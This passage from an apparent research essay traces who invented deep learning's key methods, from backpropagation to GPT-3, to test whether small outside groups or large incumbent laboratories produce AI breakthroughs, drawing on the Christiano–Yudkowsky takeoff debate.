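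None of this depends much on LLMs. Greenblatt estimated a 65% chance that LLMs will be the key to automating AI research if human-level AI arrives before 2035, and could imagine changing that to anything between 30% and 90%. Even if a new paradigm is needed, he expects a weaker version of it to come first, perhaps combined with LLMs.

### What Christiano said about small groups

The idea that weaker versions come first owes a lot to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first. He thinks this cruder AI would already transform the economy and military power, so a small group that then found the complete method would have far less of an advantage over everyone else. However, Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano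 On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, which in this debate usually means a breakthrough within a small group.

Byrnes's post originally cited Christiano as calling Yudkowsky's small-group forecast a failed prediction, but Byrnes changed the wording after a reader objected. In the cited passage, from *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano criticises Yudkowsky's understanding of how research works. He says that Yudkowsky incorrectly predicted that physicists would be wrong about the Higgs boson. He then mentions Yudkowsky's view that real AI would probably come from a small group "rather than a large industry", but doesn't say that events have refuted it.

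In another discussion in 2022, he wrote that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had during the debate with Hanson. He also wrote that the prediction wasn't yet settled.

Another participant replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and thought that nine smart people could build a leading system within a year or two. Christiano agreed that fewer than ten people had probably made each model, but said that neither model was anywhere near taking over the world and that projects were getting bigger. He thought most of the differences between laboratories came from how big a bet each was willing to make. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, a reader counted 290 names on its list of contributors, and the other participant accepted this as counterevidence.

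Christiano wrote that a start-up's ten founders can do very well, but that the company will typically have grown large before it makes its most impressive systems. If so, an outsider that finds the next paradigm may have become an incumbent by the time the method is powerful.

### Complementary assets

An outsider may also lose its invention to a company better placed to use it. In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) argued that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets. These are the other things a company needs to turn an idea into a successful product, such as factories, distributors and service staff.

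His classic example, in the revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CAT scanner. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British records and electronics company, which introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing, which EMI wasn't equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. The scanner business collapsed, and in 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, EMI had to accept a rescue by another company. General Electric later acquired the scanner business.

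Machine learning methods are also easy to copy once someone publishes them. Teece's example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect is the simplex method, an algorithm for solving optimisation problems. Secrecy may protect them better. Teece says that a trade secret protects a company only if it can sell the product without revealing the technology, and an AI company can do this by running the model on its own computers and selling access. A university group that publishes its results gives up that protection.

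It is less clear that owning computers gives the laboratories much power over an inventor, who may be able to get computing power elsewhere. Teece calls assets that are available elsewhere generic, and gives the example of a factory for running shoes. GPUs are fairly generic, since start-ups can rent them and they can run many kinds of network, although very large clusters are scarce. Customers, engineers and training data are harder to replace, but some of the engineering and data would lose value if a new paradigm displaced LLMs.

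Teece also limits the theory to industries that have settled on a dominant design. Before then, complementary assets "do not loom large", because companies are still competing over the design and produce very little. He adds that inventors are less likely to end up with the winning design when prototypes are expensive. Under this theory, incumbents therefore have the advantage if the next method needs huge training runs to become useful. If Byrnes is right that a small run is enough, an inventor could try many versions and would hardly need the incumbents' assets.

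### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept that an outsider may invent the next method and an incumbent may end up leading. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about five things:

- They disagree about who is likely to invent a new method. If outsiders invented most of the earlier ones, that would support Byrnes. Alexander could accept it and keep most of his argument, which is about who can scale a method once it exists.
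- The cost of inventing matters because Greenblatt expects new abilities to appear first at high levels of computing. Cheap demonstrations in the past would count against that, unless the methods only became impressive later, in much larger runs.
- Some improvements have a scale-dependent gain, which means that their compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of computing used. An outsider with a few chips might see little benefit from such a method and drop it. Byrnes needs the next method to work very well on a small machine.
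- Alexander's "few months of confusion" implies a short adoption lag, the time from a method's demonstration to an incumbent's use of it. If incumbents usually took longer than Byrnes's two years to adopt a method, they could easily miss the next one.
- Even a clear historical pattern might not hold now. The makers of AlexNet needed two GPUs, while the largest runs of 2025 used hundreds of millions of times as much computing. Incumbents can also use AI to search for new methods, which none of them could do in 2012.

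## Who invented deep learning, 1970 to 2012

Deep learning combines backpropagation, networks with many layers, and chips fast enough to train them. It developed over about forty years, from a Finnish master's thesis in 1970 to an image-recognition contest in 2012. Most of its inventors had very little computing power, though one important group worked for AT&T.

### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how to change each weight. Under this rule, when one quantity affects another through a third, the two effects multiply.

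Take a network with only two weights. It multiplies an input of 2 by the first weight, which is 1, to get a middle value of 2. It multiplies that by the second weight, which is 3, to get an output of 6. The right answer is 5. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, measured error as half the square of the difference, which here is ½ × (6 − 5)² = 0.5. The program then works backwards from the output:

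| A tiny increase in | raises the error by this many times as much |
|---|---|
| the output | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| the second weight | 1 × 2 (the middle value) = 2 |
| the middle value | 1 × 3 (the second weight) = 3 |
| the first weight | 3 × 2 (the input) = 6 |

Both weights are too high, and changing the first has three times as much effect as changing the second. If the program lowers each weight by a hundredth of its number in the table, the weights become 0.94 and 2.98. The output falls to 5.60 and the error to 0.18.

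In a real network, each unit also passes its total through a curve, and the correction is multiplied by the curve's slope as well. Many early researchers modelled neurons as switches that are either on or off. A switch has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so no correction gets through.

Backpropagation also takes little computation. The program works out the effect of the middle value once and reuses it for every weight that feeds into that value. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the whole network would take *n* + 1 runs for *n* weights. With backpropagation, computing the output and all the slopes usually takes only about 1.5 times as much work as computing the output alone, according to the mathematician Philip Wolfe, quoted in Griewank's *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012). Without that saving, training a network with 60 million weights would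 be impractical.

### Helsinki, Harvard and San Diego

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and wasn't working on neural networks. He told Griewank that the idea came to him in a park in Copenhagen, where people from Helsinki had to go for heavy computing jobs because Helsinki's one IBM computer was smaller. Linnainmaa published some of the results in English in 1976, but didn't promote them as a way to calculate slopes with little computation, and hardly anyone noticed until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank credits a chemical engineering group with using the method about five years before Linnainmaa, and control theorists had closely related methods in the early 1960s.

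Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out by about 1971 how to train a layered network by backpropagation. By his account, in a 1993 interview quoted in the online essay *backstory of backpropagation*, his thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard PhD. He asked Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the most influential people in AI, for support, but Minsky declined because the method contradicted the biologists' official model of a neuron as a switch. Werbos lost his funding and spent three months in a slum apartment without money for food.

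The political scientist Karl Deutsch then asked Werbos to fit a model of nationalism to real data, a problem ten graduate students had failed to solve. Backpropagation made the calculation fast enough, and Werbos got his PhD in 1974. He then took government jobs where, he says, his results were too politically sensitive to publish. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, Werbos described the first efficient use of the method in a neural network in 1981. This account comes mostly from Werbos himself. In Mind Matters' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he also recalls being advised to write his thesis on the part of his work that others could understand, which sounds more like ordinary supervision.

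David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, reinvented backpropagation in 1982 without knowing about Werbos's work. His collaborator Geoffrey Hinton argued that it wouldn't work. Hinton preferred his own Boltzmann machine, a network of on-off units with a more elegant theory, and spent over a year trying to make it learn reliably. When he gave up, he asked his research group for someone to program backpropagation. All ten students refused, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend.

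The 1986 paper appeared in *Nature*. Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon, and his two co-authors were at San Diego. The System Development Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research paid for the work. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), an earlier report by the same three people, says the Navy's share came from its personnel and training research programme. The experiments were tiny, and one network learned to recognise whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. Another learned 100 facts about two family trees and then correctly filled in four facts it hadn't seen.

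Nobody had yet shown that backpropagation could beat rival methods on a practical problem. Rumelhart and colleagues had shown that the middle units came to represent useful things, such as a person's generation, without anyone specifying them. They had also answered the common objection that training would get stuck at settings where every small change makes the error worse, by reporting that this very rarely mattered in their experiments.

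People still argue about who deserves credit for backpropagation. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), Schmidhuber gives priority to Linnainmaa and complains that several people who republished the method in the 1980s didn't cite earlier work. Schmidhuber has a stake in the dispute, since he claims much of the later history for his own group, but Hinton largely agrees with him on this point. Synced (2020) quotes Hinton as saying that press reports calling him the inventor are "completely wrong". The *backstory* essay credits Werbos, who both had the idea early and influenced the people who used it.

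The choice of inventor matters less than one might expect to the question of where shifts come from. The candidates include a master's student, a doctoral student with no money and a psychologist with a Navy grant, and only Hinton belonged to a leading AI laboratory. The choice does change the date of the invention by up to sixteen years. Minsky said in 1991 that computers in 1970 had perhaps been too slow and expensive for the method anyway, and Schmidhuber estimated that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985.

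### A broadcaster and a telephone company

In the 1986 network, every unit had its own weights for every input. This is wasteful for images, because an edge looks much the same in the top left corner as in the bottom right. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights across the whole image and records where they match. Further layers shrink the result, so that a feature's exact position matters less, and detect combinations of the features found by earlier layers.

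Kunihiko Fukushima designed the first network of this kind, the Neocognitron, in 1979 at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher writing in Communications of the ACM, traces the design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Fukushima didn't train it with backpropagation. He counts as an outsider because NHK, though large, was not one of the best-equipped places in the world for AI.

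Yann LeCun took the next step at AT&T Bell Laboratories, which was one of the richest industrial laboratories in the world. LeCun had developed a version of backpropagation himself in 1985, spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, and joined Bell Labs in 1988. The following year he and six colleagues published *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. They trained a convolutional network on about 7,300 digits from envelopes that the US Postal Service had supplied. It had nearly 65,000 connections but, because many of them shared a weight, fewer than 10,000 weights. After three days of training on a Sun workstation it misread 5% of the digits in a separate test set. (Alex Waibel had already combined the same ingredients for speech in 1987, at a Japanese telecommunications institute.)

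LeCun's work at Bell Labs is the clearest counterexample to the claim that outsiders make the breakthroughs. Bell Labs deserves credit for the demonstration, and for a share of the invention if that includes training by backpropagation. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes how the lab paid LeCun's salary, gave him skilled colleagues and worked on special neural-network chips. But the training ran on one workstation, which a good university department could also have bought. By the mid-1990s banks were using the technology, and it eventually read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

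The support vector machine, which also came out of Bell Labs, then pushed neural networks out of fashion. It finds the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin, and unlike a neural network, it always finds the best solution to the problem it is set. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an interview in which Hinton recalled that the method did better than backpropagation on handwritten digits, and that the machine learning community "really lost interest" as a result.

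### Long short-term memory

Text and speech arrive in sequence, so a network that processes them needs some kind of memory. A recurrent network gets one by feeding its state at each step into the next. Backpropagation trains the network by passing a correction back through every step, and each step multiplies that correction by some factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the correction to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow nearly 14,000-fold.

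Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, with Schmidhuber as his adviser. Their solution, *Long Short-Term Memory* (LSTM, 1997), adds memory cells that carry a value from one step to the next with a weight of exactly 1, so the correction neither shrinks nor grows. Small units called gates learn when to write to a cell and when to read from it. By 1997 Schmidhuber had moved to IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. Germany's public research foundation, the DFG, had supported the work.

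The experiments needed very little computing. In one of them, a network with just 93 weights read a sequence of up to 1,000 numbers and learned to add the two that were marked. Earlier recurrent networks couldn't learn to connect inputs so far apart, but the problems were artificial and few people outside the specialty cared about them. Alex Graves, a former student of Schmidhuber's, gave a more convincing demonstration in 2009, when he won several handwriting-recognition contests with an LSTM network.

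LSTM isn't one of the eight shifts in the tally, because the transformer displaced it before most of the field had settled on it. But it was the standard design for translation and speech for a few years, and attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. Counting it would add another invention from a small university group.

### The Canadian revival

By the early 2000s neural networks had few supporters. Malik recalls a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural computation directed by Hinton, by then a professor at the University of Toronto. CIFAR is largely publicly funded and pays researchers at different universities to work together. The programme's members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of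 the University of Montreal. Its modest funding went mostly on meetings and shared work, not computers.

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, which offered a way to avoid the difficulty of training many layers at once. The first layer learns to model the patterns in the raw images without labels. Its outputs become the training data for the second layer, and so on. At the end, ordinary training with labels adjusts the whole stack. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.25% of the test images, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine and about 1.5% for a network trained with plain backpropagation.

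The margin was small, and convolutional networks already did better on the same digits. Schmidhuber also points out that he had published a form of layer-by-layer pretraining in 1991. The 2006 paper mattered mostly because it persuaded more people to try deep networks again. Within a few years, researchers found that they mostly didn't need pretraining if they had a fast enough chip.

### Training on graphics chips

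Researchers had used GPUs for small networks since 2004. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard at Microsoft trained convolutional networks on a GPU about four times faster than on an ordinary processor. So an incumbent had this idea early, but used it for reading documents and didn't turn it into a new approach to computer vision.

Programming a GPU became much easier after the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA in late 2006. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used it for *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). Their program ran up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor, which cut the time to train a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser with CUDA the same year. According to Understanding AI, Hinton told a conference of a thousand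 researchers to buy Nvidia cards, and the company then turned down his request for a free one.

In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA trained plain layered networks by ordinary backpropagation, without pretraining or convolution, on a single gaming graphics card. They made extra training examples by stretching and rotating the digits. The best network had about 12 million weights, took under five days to train and got 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong.

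The same group then built a convolutional version, DanNet, which won four image contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012. In one, on traffic signs, Schmidhuber's *Annotated history* credits it with the first superhuman result in such a contest. Under a strict reading of "demonstration", this is when deep networks on GPUs first beat their rivals, and the credit goes to the Lugano group. But most people in computer vision weren't convinced. By Malik's account, they regarded MNIST as a toy dataset, and he told Hinton that convincing them would take results on the photographs the field used.

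### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a new assistant professor at Princeton, began collecting those photographs in 2007. She had noticed as a graduate student that vision programs improved when they had more varied examples. She planned to find about a thousand pictures for each of some 22,000 kinds of object. She took the list of kinds from WordNet, a database of English words that other Princeton researchers had spent twenty years building.

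Li planned to hire students to check the pictures, until she and the graduate student Jia Deng calculated that it would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, cut this to about two years. Even so, Li writes that her laboratory spent those years "on the knife-edge of our finances". She told Dave Gershgorn, for a 2017 Quartz article, that the project had won none of the federal grants she applied for. The finished collection held 14 million images, and three people had looked at each one.

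The objections came from colleagues. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". Olga Russakovsky, who later worked on the project, explains in Schwarz's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked* (2025) that "prestige comes from building models", so most people didn't see why collecting data would be interesting. Li had one senior ally, Kai Li (no relation), whose graduate students helped build ImageNet. When she presented it at the main computer vision conference in 2009, the organisers gave her a poster rather than a talk.

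To attract attention, Li started an annual contest in 2010 on a subset of 1,000 categories. Entries using support vector machines won the first two years, and the second winner barely improved on the first. Fewer teams entered in 2011 than in 2010, and Li began to wonder whether the critics were right.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's graduate students in Toronto, entered the 2012 contest with AlexNet. It had eight layers with adjustable weights. Five were convolutional, and the last three connected every unit to every unit in the layer before. Understanding AI notes that the design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but AlexNet had 60 million weights, up from 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network.

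The network was too big for the memory of one graphics card, so Krizhevsky split each layer across two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. The cards exchanged results only at certain layers, which saved time. Each unit output zero when its total input was negative and the total itself when it was positive. Unlike the usual curve, this function doesn't flatten out as the total grows, and a small test network learned about six times faster with it. During training, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the final layers so that no unit could rely too heavily on another. Training took five to six days. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to the Computer History Museum, which published the code in 2025.

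The contest allowed each program five guesses per image. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, but one network alone had an error rate of about 18% and would have won easily. Malik, who was at the workshop where Krizhevsky presented the results, says everyone was impressed but argued about whether the method would work on other tasks. Within months, Google bought the company that Hinton and his students had formed, and within a year or two the method clearly worked on other tasks.

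### Sixteen thousand processor cores

Google was already working on neural networks, with far more hardware. Quoc Le, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues published *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* in 2012. They trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The network learned from 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats' faces.

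A year later, Adam Coates, Brody Huval and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, trained a network of the same size in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each (*Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems*, 2013). With sixteen machines, they could train one about eleven times larger. Wired put the cost of Google's system at $1 million and a comparable GPU system at about $20,000.

Andrew Ng helped lead both projects, so the cheaper one benefited from what he had learned from the first. Replicating a result is also easier than getting it the first time. Still, the comparison makes Google's lead in computing look much smaller than the number of cores suggests, because ordinary processors are so inefficient for this work. Google had also bet on learning without labels, which most supporters of neural networks then thought was important. The two students who used labelled photographs and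 gaming cards had a better approach for the task, and Google could have tried it at any time.

### Salaries and sceptics

Apart from Bell Labs and Google, none of these groups had unusual amounts of computing, but many of the people had job security, which Yudkowsky's basement team would lack. Hinton had a professorship through most of the years when his methods were unfashionable. Fukushima had his job at NHK, LeCun had his at Bell Labs, and Schmidhuber had his institute. Their positions allowed them to be wrong for a decade or more. Werbos didn't have that security, and his work had little influence until long after he had done it. Security seems to have mattered more for continuing to work on an idea than for coming up with it, since Linnainmaa, Werbos, Hochreiter and Krizhevsky were all students.

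That pattern comes from a list of people who turned out to be right. Many professors have spent secure careers on methods that never worked, but histories rarely cover them.

Resistance to deep learning came mostly from thesis committees, reviewers and colleagues, and in Hinton's case from his own students, rather than from companies. Bell Labs employed LeCun, Microsoft tried GPUs in 2006 and worked with Hinton on speech in 2009, and Google paid for its 16,000 cores before AlexNet. Arrow's replacement effect explains little of the academic resistance, because a university department has no product revenue to protect, although concern for reputation may have a similar effect.

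*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao and Li, 2025) tracked the research topics of 5,359 people over the ten years after AlexNet. All of them had published at the two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. Researchers who had been more successful before 2013 moved to the new topics more slowly, and their later papers ranked lower in citations. Citations depend on which topics are popular, so a lower rank doesn't prove that the work got worse. The researchers who did best moved towards deep learning while keeping some connection to what they already knew.

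## Who invented transformers, language models and reasoning models

By 2014 the large companies were convinced of deep learning's value and had hired some of the people who had made it work. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students behind AlexNet, was working on machine translation at Google. Companies produced most of the advances that followed, but the attention mechanism came from a university.

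### Attention

Neural translation systems of the time used two recurrent networks. One encoded the sentence as a single list of numbers, and the other wrote the translation from that list. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le built such a system from two LSTMs in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). Five copies together scored 34.8 on BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. A standard phrase-based system, which combined translations of short phrases, scored 33.3. This was the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based one in a large test. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs.

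The list held 8,000 numbers however long the sentence was, so long sentences seemed likely to cause trouble. The Google team found that feeding in the sentence backwards helped a lot, raising one network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. They couldn't fully explain why, but thought it helped by bringing the first words of the sentence closer to the first words of the translation.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, dealt with the problem more directly. Their network kept a separate list for every word of the original. Before writing each word of the translation, it scored all the original words for relevance and took a weighted average of their lists. This method, called attention, raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 when they trained on sentences of up to 50 words, and longer training raised it to 28.5. The phrase-based system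 still scored higher, except on sentences with no rare words.

The two papers came out within ten days of each other in September 2014. Google's system translated better, but the field kept attention, the method in the other paper. Dzmitry Bahdanau, a student at Jacobs University Bremen, wrote that paper with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. They trained their best network on one graphics card for 252 hours, or ten and a half GPU-days. Google's five networks, at ten days on eight cards each, would have needed about 400 GPU-days. Canadian public agencies provided most of the Montreal group's support.

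Alex Graves had used a similar mechanism in 2013 to generate handwriting, but his could only move forwards along the text. Translation also requires moving backwards, because French reverses the words of "European Economic Area". Both Graves's version and Bahdanau's came from outsiders, so attention fits the small-group view well.

### How the transformer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and let the words of a sentence attend to one another. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers. The query stands for the information that would help to interpret the word, the key is what other words' queries are compared with, and the value holds the information to pass on. The formula is:

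Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ ÷ √*d*) *V*

The matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. *QK*ᵀ gives a score for each pair of words by multiplying one word's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

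The table shows the calculation for the word "bank" in "river bank flooded", with *d* set to 4, so its square root is 2. The last column is one entry from each word's value, which in this made-up example records how much the word has to do with water.

| Word | Score against the query for "bank" | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Water entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
| bank | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 2 |
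| flooded | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 8 |

The new entry for "bank" is 0.67 × 10 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.24 × 8, or about 8.8, up from 2, so the network now represents the word as a riverbank rather than a lender. Training finds the weights that produce useful queries, keys and values.

The formula divides by √*d* because scores tend to grow with the length of the lists. Very large scores would give one word nearly all the weight, so small changes would have almost no effect and training would stall. The transformer runs eight of these calculations side by side in each layer so that they can pick up different relationships. With only one, translation quality fell by 0.9 BLEU. Because the formula ignores word order, the network adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

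An LSTM has to finish one word before it can start the next, because each step needs the memory left by the last. A 50-word sentence takes 50 steps in a row, and extra processors can't shorten the queue. A transformer handles all the words at once. During training the correct translation is already available, so the network can practise predicting every word of it simultaneously, with a mask to hide the later words from each prediction. (A finished transformer still writes one word at a time.)

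Attention also needs less arithmetic than recurrence on short texts. For a text of *n* words, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, an attention layer needs roughly *n*² × *d* operations and a recurrent layer needs roughly *n* × *d*². With 50 words and lists of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence. Attention loses this advantage once the text has more words than each list has numbers, but its operations can still run in parallel.

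### Eight people and eight chips

All eight inventors of the transformer developed it at Google. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first working versions. Noam Shazeer proposed dividing attention scores by the square root of the key dimension and running several attention operations in parallel. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tested variants. Aidan Gomez, from the University of Toronto, and Łukasz Kaiser wrote much of the software.

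Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days. The larger one scored 28.4 on English to German translation, two points better than any previous system, including combinations of several networks. They estimated that training it took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, three times OpenAI's figure for the transformer, apparently because OpenAI assumed that the chips did useful work only a third of the time.

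The transformer came from inside an incumbent, but an outsider could have met its computing budget. In 2016, Nvidia launched a computer with eight P100 GPUs for $129,000, a price that a good university department could have paid. "Attention Is All You Need" reports results for 20 versions of the English-to-German model. Training those 20 would have taken about two weeks on that computer, though the team tried many more.

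An outsider would not necessarily have found the transformer. Google could pay eight people to work on one idea, and some of them had already worked on closely related ones. Uszkoreit had co-written a 2016 paper that used attention without a recurrent network. Other large laboratories were also trying to avoid the slow step-by-step processing. DeepMind had a translator based on convolution, called ByteNet, and Facebook published another a month before the transformer. If Google's team hadn't found the transformer, another company might well have done so. But university researchers had also used attention within a single sentence by then, so a university can't be ruled out.

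### Pretraining before GPT

In 2003, Bengio and colleagues in Montreal trained a neural network to predict the next word in a text. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google showed that such a network could first learn from unlabelled text and then learn to sort documents into categories, but it needed millions of documents from the same field to do well.

*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) got this to work with general text. Jeremy Howard was at the University of San Francisco and fast.ai, a small organisation that teaches deep learning. Sebastian Ruder was at the National University of Ireland in Galway and the Dublin company Aylien. They trained an LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia and then on text from the target task, before training it to classify that text. In the last stage they trained the final layer first and gradually added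 the earlier ones, so that the network wouldn't lose what it had learned.

Their method cut errors by 18–24% on most of the six tests they tried. On film reviews, a pretrained network given 100 labelled examples did as well as a network without pretraining given 1,000, or 10,000 if the pretrained network could also read 50,000 unlabelled reviews. They argued that pretraining had always been a sound idea, but people hadn't known how to do the later training properly. This was in January 2018, five months before GPT. By the strict definition of a demonstration, outsiders have a good claim to language pretraining, although pretraining on 103 million words was not large-scale.

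### GPT and the size of OpenAI

GPT replaced the LSTM with a transformer. Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI trained it on about 5 gigabytes of text from several thousand books, then adapted it to each task. GPT beat the previous best on 12 of the 15 scores OpenAI listed, which covered tasks such as answering exam questions and choosing the right ending for a story. In its announcement, OpenAI credited both Dai and Le's work and Howard and Ruder's.

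Training took a month on one machine with eight GPUs. OpenAI calculated the total compute as 0.96 petaflop/s-days, which is about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 1/1,800 of what AlphaGo Zero had used the year before. OpenAI was optimistic because it was using ordinary hardware and a small dataset, which left a lot of room to scale up.

OpenAI had grown quickly on donations. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that it spent $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. It had 113 employees in 2018, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. DeepMind lost about £470 million that year, more than ten times what OpenAI spent. However, OpenAI had paid Sutskever, its research director, $1.9 million in 2016, and it trained its Dota 2 system on 256 GPUs. Measured by spending, OpenAI was an outsider in 2018, but it could compete with Google for staff.

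Either way, GPT used a small part of OpenAI's resources. The 2018 filing lists the Dota 2 system and a robot hand as the year's technical accomplishments and doesn't mention GPT, even though OpenAI signed it in November 2019, nine months after announcing GPT-2. Whoever filled in the form may not have been following the research closely, but the omission suggests that an important method can look like a side project even inside the laboratory that has it.

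### Scaling laws

A laboratory that wants to spend millions on one model needs some idea of what it will get. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured this at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech on larger and larger shares of the available data. In each case, the error followed the same kind of curve:

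error = *a* × (amount of data)^*b*

The exponent *b* ranged from −0.07 to −0.35. For translation it was −0.128, so ten times as much data cut the error by about a quarter, and halving the error would have taken about 225 times as much. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time, far more than any of the inventions described so far had required.

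Before Baidu, theorists such as Shun-ichi Amari had predicted curves of this form in the early 1990s, though with much steeper exponents. Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft had seen something similar in 2001, with up to a billion words of text. Baidu's formula also couldn't predict how well a model of a given size would do, which a planner would need to know. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed this out and proposed a way to predict error from model size and data together.

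In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University working with OpenAI, and colleagues reported that the prediction error of transformer language models fell smoothly as their size, data and computing grew. Ten times as much computing cut the error by about 11%. Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors, had earlier worked on a speech recogniser at Baidu whose error rate fell in the same way with more data. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives Baidu and OpenAI most of the credit for showing by experiment that bigger models trained on more data do better. The mathematics is simple, and university theorists had worked out much of it first, but few university groups could have run the experiments.

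### GPT-3

OpenAI was an incumbent by the time it trained GPT-3. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that this was cash and not just credit for Microsoft's computers (*OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised*, 2019). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in the same article that building human-level AI was "actually a really expensive endeavor".

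The calculation of GPT-3's training compute in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) is a short one:

6 operations × 174.6 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

A token is a word or part of a word, and the six operations come from the same 2 × 3 as in OpenAI's count for AlexNet. The total is about twice AlphaGo Zero's and nearly 4,000 times GPT's. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, estimated that the run would have cost $4.6 million at the lowest cloud prices of the time.

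GPT needed further training for each new task. GPT-3 could often do a new task given a few examples in the prompt, but this ability depended heavily on the model's size. A version with 13 billion weights, trained with about a fourteenth of the computing power, got two-digit addition right only about half the time, while the full model almost always got it right. A group with a hundredth of OpenAI's computing power would have seen little sign of this ability and might reasonably have given up.

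That makes GPT-3 the first demonstration among the eight shifts to need very large amounts of computing, provided the shift is to models that can take on new tasks from a prompt. If the shift was to pretraining, the demonstration came in 2018 and needed little computing, and GPT-3 belongs to the scaling stage. The later date seems better, because today's chatbots work from prompts instead of being retrained for every job. But the choice of date determines whether a small group could have carried out the demonstration.

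### Learning from human feedback

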